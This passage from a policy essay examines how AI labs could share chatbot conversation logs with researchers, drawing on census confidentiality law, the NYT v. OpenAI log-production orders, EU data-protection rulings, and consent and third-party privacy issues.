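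None of this would reveal a failure that nobody had asked about. Clio's open-ended clusters can reveal unexpected patterns, but only those that appear in enough users' conversations. Clio would either drop the conversation about the wrong earthquake or merge it into a broader cluster about natural disasters. Because a new kind of failure will usually affect only a few users at first, a lab could keep the clusters below the minimum size and let a few approved researchers read them under supervision.

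## Legal protection and consent

Supervised access protects the pharmacist from careless researchers, but not from a court, the police or a lab manager who wants her log for another purpose. Statistical offices also get demands for the records they hold, and in many countries the law lets them refuse.

### What census law promises

The main US law is Title 13 of the US Code, and the Census Bureau's *Title 13* gives the text of its two central sections. Section 9 bars officials from using people's answers for anything except statistics, publishing anything that identifies a person or business, or showing individual answers to anyone who has not sworn an oath. Under section 214, staff who break these rules face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that a general sentencing law may allow larger fines.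 Researchers who take the oath to work in a secure data centre face the same penalties.

The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (CIPSEA) covers data that federal agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality for statistical use only. It prohibits any use, including law enforcement, that affects the rights or benefits of an identifiable person. Under the current U.S. Code, an agency may disclose identifiable data for a nonstatistical purpose only if the person gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves. The maximum fine for a violation is $250,000. Agencies can also appoint outsiders as agents by contract, and these agents face the same limits and criminal penalties as staff.

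If conversation logs had this legal status, a researcher could use them to count how many pharmacists suspect a colleague of theft, but a licensing board could not obtain a pharmacist's log to discipline her for working on two hours' sleep.

Title 13 also protects census records in court. After the 1980 census, Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, wanted the Bureau's address records so they could show that it had missed people. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that they could not get the records through either a freedom of information request or discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

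Until 1962, the law protecting census forms did not cover the copies that companies kept. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates monopolies, asked the Census Bureau for companies' census forms in the 1950s. A Bureau official told the Commission's staff to send out their own questionnaire, but they replied that companies would have answered the census more honestly because the Bureau had promised confidentiality. The Commission then demanded the companies' copies, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the St. Regis Paper Company had to hand over its own. Congress made such copies immune the following year. An AI lab that sends logs to a university creates a similar copy, and in most cases no law would protect it.

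British law offers weaker protection. Under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information held by the UK's statistics authority faces up to two years in prison. But the act allows disclosure under a court order, for a criminal investigation, or to an intelligence service in the interests of national security.

### Draft evaders and Japanese Americans

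Before the 1910 census, President Taft proclaimed that it had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that no answer could harm the person who gave it. During the First World War, officials used the answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. They argued that a proclamation was not law, and the confidentiality clause Congress passed in 1909 covered only businesses.

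By the Second World War the law protected individuals too, but in March 1942 Congress suspended that protection for war-related uses. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), Anderson and Seltzer found that the Bureau had helped lobby for the change. The Bureau gave officials block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the government send them to internment camps. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and addresses of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the Bureau supplied them within seven days. HeraldNet puts the number of people at 79.

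This was legal at the time, and Congress restored confidentiality in 1947. The Bureau denied for decades that it had released any names. Adding noise to published tables could not have protected those 79 people, because the Bureau held their names and chose to hand them over. The block figures did harm without naming anyone, so a lab should also consider whether its statistics could expose a whole group.

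### The voter report of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the Census Bureau posted *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, which names no authors. The paper linked a commercial file of voters to immigration, visa and Social Security records, and counted over 24,000 noncitizens among about 128 million voters. That is 0.019 percent, a share so small that errors in linking the records could account for all of it.

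The American Statistical Association (2026) called the work contrary to law because its purpose was not statistical. The law defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying their members. The report appears to meet that definition, since it gives only rounded counts and the team says it never saw any names. But the team had to decide whether each person appeared to have voted illegally, and a list of those who did would be valuable to prosecutors.

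*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) reports that Georgia's top election official promptly asked the Bureau for all the identifying information on the 400 people it had counted there. A 2019 presidential order, quoted in a note to the U.S. Code, stated that Title 13 protects agency records the Bureau obtains for the census, and that nobody may use protected information for immigration enforcement against individuals. At the end of August, Richer (2026) could not say in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* whether the Bureau would pass the records to the states or the police.

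The report suggests that new leaders can broaden the meaning of "statistical" without changing the law, though it is not evidence that the Bureau has given away anyone's answers. A Bureau employee told Wang and colleagues that career staff had not done the analysis, and that the team included people affiliated with a think tank allied to President Trump. The meaning of "safety research" would be at least as easy to broaden, so a lab's contracts should list the permitted uses and give someone outside the company the power to rule on new ones.

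Governments protect records they collect to run a service less strictly than records they collect for statistics. In February 2026 an appeals court declined to restrict an agreement that lets immigration officers request information from the US tax authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Conversation logs are more like tax records than census forms, because a company keeps them to provide its product.

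### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed.

The 20 million logs are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excludes business and education accounts and software that connects to the models directly. It also excludes temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

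In October OpenAI changed its offer. It would search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered the whole sample, because even unrelated conversations could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the safeguards she relied on:

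- the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million
- OpenAI's removal of identifying details
- a protective order that limits what the parties may do with the material.

OpenAI objected that most of the logs were irrelevant and that Wang should have chosen the method least intrusive to its users. It cited a case in which an appeals court had been protective of wiretapped phone calls. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He found that no legal authority required the least intrusive method, and that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

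Sampling, the first safeguard, protects any one user less than it seems to, because the chance of being included rises with the number of conversations. If the sample contains one log in a thousand, the chance that it includes at least one of the pharmacist's fifteen conversations is about 1.5 percent. For someone with 1,000 conversations, it is 63 percent. The second safeguard has the weaknesses of all masking, and Anderson Kill notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how thorough its masking was. The protective order therefore provides much of the privacy protection, as the rules of a secure data centre do.

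OpenAI has since complied. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its access controls are meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. It also points out that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and in July the publishers accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked for sanctions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

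The publishers' lawyers got far more text than any safety researcher outside the labs is known to have had. Their argument against OpenAI's search offer also applies to research, because a party that receives only the results of someone else's search cannot check what that search missed.

### When Europe treats data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Masked logs remain personal data for the lab, which still has the originals. Until the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025, it was less clear whether they are also personal data for a researcher who has only the masked version.

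The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether it owed them compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, agreed with them. A lower court overturned that decision, and the Court of Justice then set aside the lower court's judgment. It decided three points:

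1. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not analyse its content to establish that.
2. Coded data are not personal data for everyone. They may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people.
3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects them. The Board had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

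The second point helps a lab that uses a secure setting. For a researcher with no key, no internet access and no acquaintance with the users, the logs might count as anonymous data. They probably would not if the researcher had a downloaded copy, since models with web search have identified people from masked interviews. Publicly released logs are even harder to treat as anonymous, because readers could include someone like the pharmacist's manager, who might recognize the pharmacist.

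The third point means that even if a lab anonymizes the logs before sharing them, it must still tell users in its privacy notice, when it collects their conversations, that outside researchers may receive them.

### Asking users

A census office does not need consent, because answering is compulsory and the law protects the answers. A lab not covered by such a law could share only the logs of people who agree to sharing.

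One way to get consent is to ask people as they start to chat, as WildChat did with its two consent screens. Another is to ask people to donate their logs. Most large chatbots let users download their history, and EU law gives people a right to a copy of their data. Laura Boeschoten and colleagues at Utrecht University built a tool called Port for such donations. It opens the download on the person's own computer, extracts the parts a study needs and shows them to the person, who then decides whether to send them. The logs that Moore and colleagues analysed in 2026 were donated.

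Researchers can also pay a panel. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and collected over 300,000 messages. Four weeks is long enough to see slow drift like the pharmacist's. But a problem that affects one user in 10,000 would have only about a 9 percent chance of appearing among 981 people, and participants who know that researchers will read their messages may not confide in the chatbot as she did.

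Volunteers differ from other users in ways that distort estimates. Suppose 1 percent of users have had a delusional conversation, and they are five times as likely as others to donate their logs, perhaps because a support group asked them to. They would make up 4.8 percent of donors. The error can also go the other way, because people who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to think anything went wrong, and so may be less likely to donate. A lab could measure this bias by running the same grader on the logs of donors and of a random sample of all users, and publishing both rates.

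Consent also has to match what people think they are agreeing to. In summer 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to let search engines find it. *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option within days, but *404 Media* later reported that a researcher had already saved nearly 100,000 shared chats.

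Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. If a log is held in a secure setting, the lab can delete it and stop further work on it, but cannot remove its influence from published results. After a public release, the lab can only delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs. A lab could reduce regrets by showing donors the edited text and then waiting a month before anyone else sees it. It should not publicly release logs that people may later want to withdraw.

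### The colleague's side

Even if the pharmacist agrees to everything, her colleague has not consented and may not know that the log exists. Judge Stein's point that users had shared their words voluntarily does not apply to him.

European law treats her accusation as information about both of them. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. British law also places alleged offences, like the one she describes, under the same special restrictions as criminal convictions. If a lab published the log in England and readers recognised him, he might also be able to sue for defamation.

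Asking the colleague's permission would do more harm than good, because the lab would have to find out who he is and tell him what the user said. Census law avoids this problem. One person usually fills in the form for a whole household, and the law protects everyone on it, whether or not they agreed. A lab has to protect the colleague by other means, such as masking him as carefully as the user and keeping accusations inside a secure setting. Donors could flag conversations about other people for exclusion, but a study of endorsed accusations would need those conversations.

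### Contract or statute

A lab could copy much of census law by contract, but a contract binds only the people who sign it.

| Protection | By contract? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research use only | Yes | New owners or managers could change the terms for future logs |
| No attempts to identify anyone | Yes, with damages and loss of access | Criminal penalties |
| Training, audits and output checks | Yes | Little |
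| Refusal of court orders | No | The lab can only promise to object and, where the law allows, to warn the user |
| Rights for people mentioned in logs | Partly | They would have to learn of a breach before they could sue |

Existing laws fill some of these gaps. In the UK it is a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them, though people who test how well the protection works have a defence. In the US, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health bars researchers from disclosing identifiable data in legal proceedings without the consent of the person the data describe. Federally funded health studies that collect such data get one automatically, and others can apply. A university study that looks for signs of delusion in donated logs could probably qualify, but one that looks for spreadsheet errors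 probably could not. The certificate would cover only the university's copy of the logs, so the lab's original could still be subpoenaed.

A lab might also give a sample to a federal statistical agency, which could pledge confidentiality under CIPSEA and appoint researchers as its agents. No lab is known to have tried this. Counting failures across many users would fit the law's definition of a statistical purpose, but a close reading of one pharmacist's conversations over three weeks might not, because the definition covers the study of groups. Users who have followed the dispute over the voter report might not want a government agency to hold their conversations.

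Sam Altman has argued since June 2025 that conversations with an AI need a legal privilege like those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would meet strong opposition because it would keep some evidence out of court. A narrower law could make only the research copy immune from legal process and punish anyone who misused it. Courts could still order the lab to produce the original under the usual rules, but sharing the log for research would not increase the pharmacist's exposure to a lawsuit.
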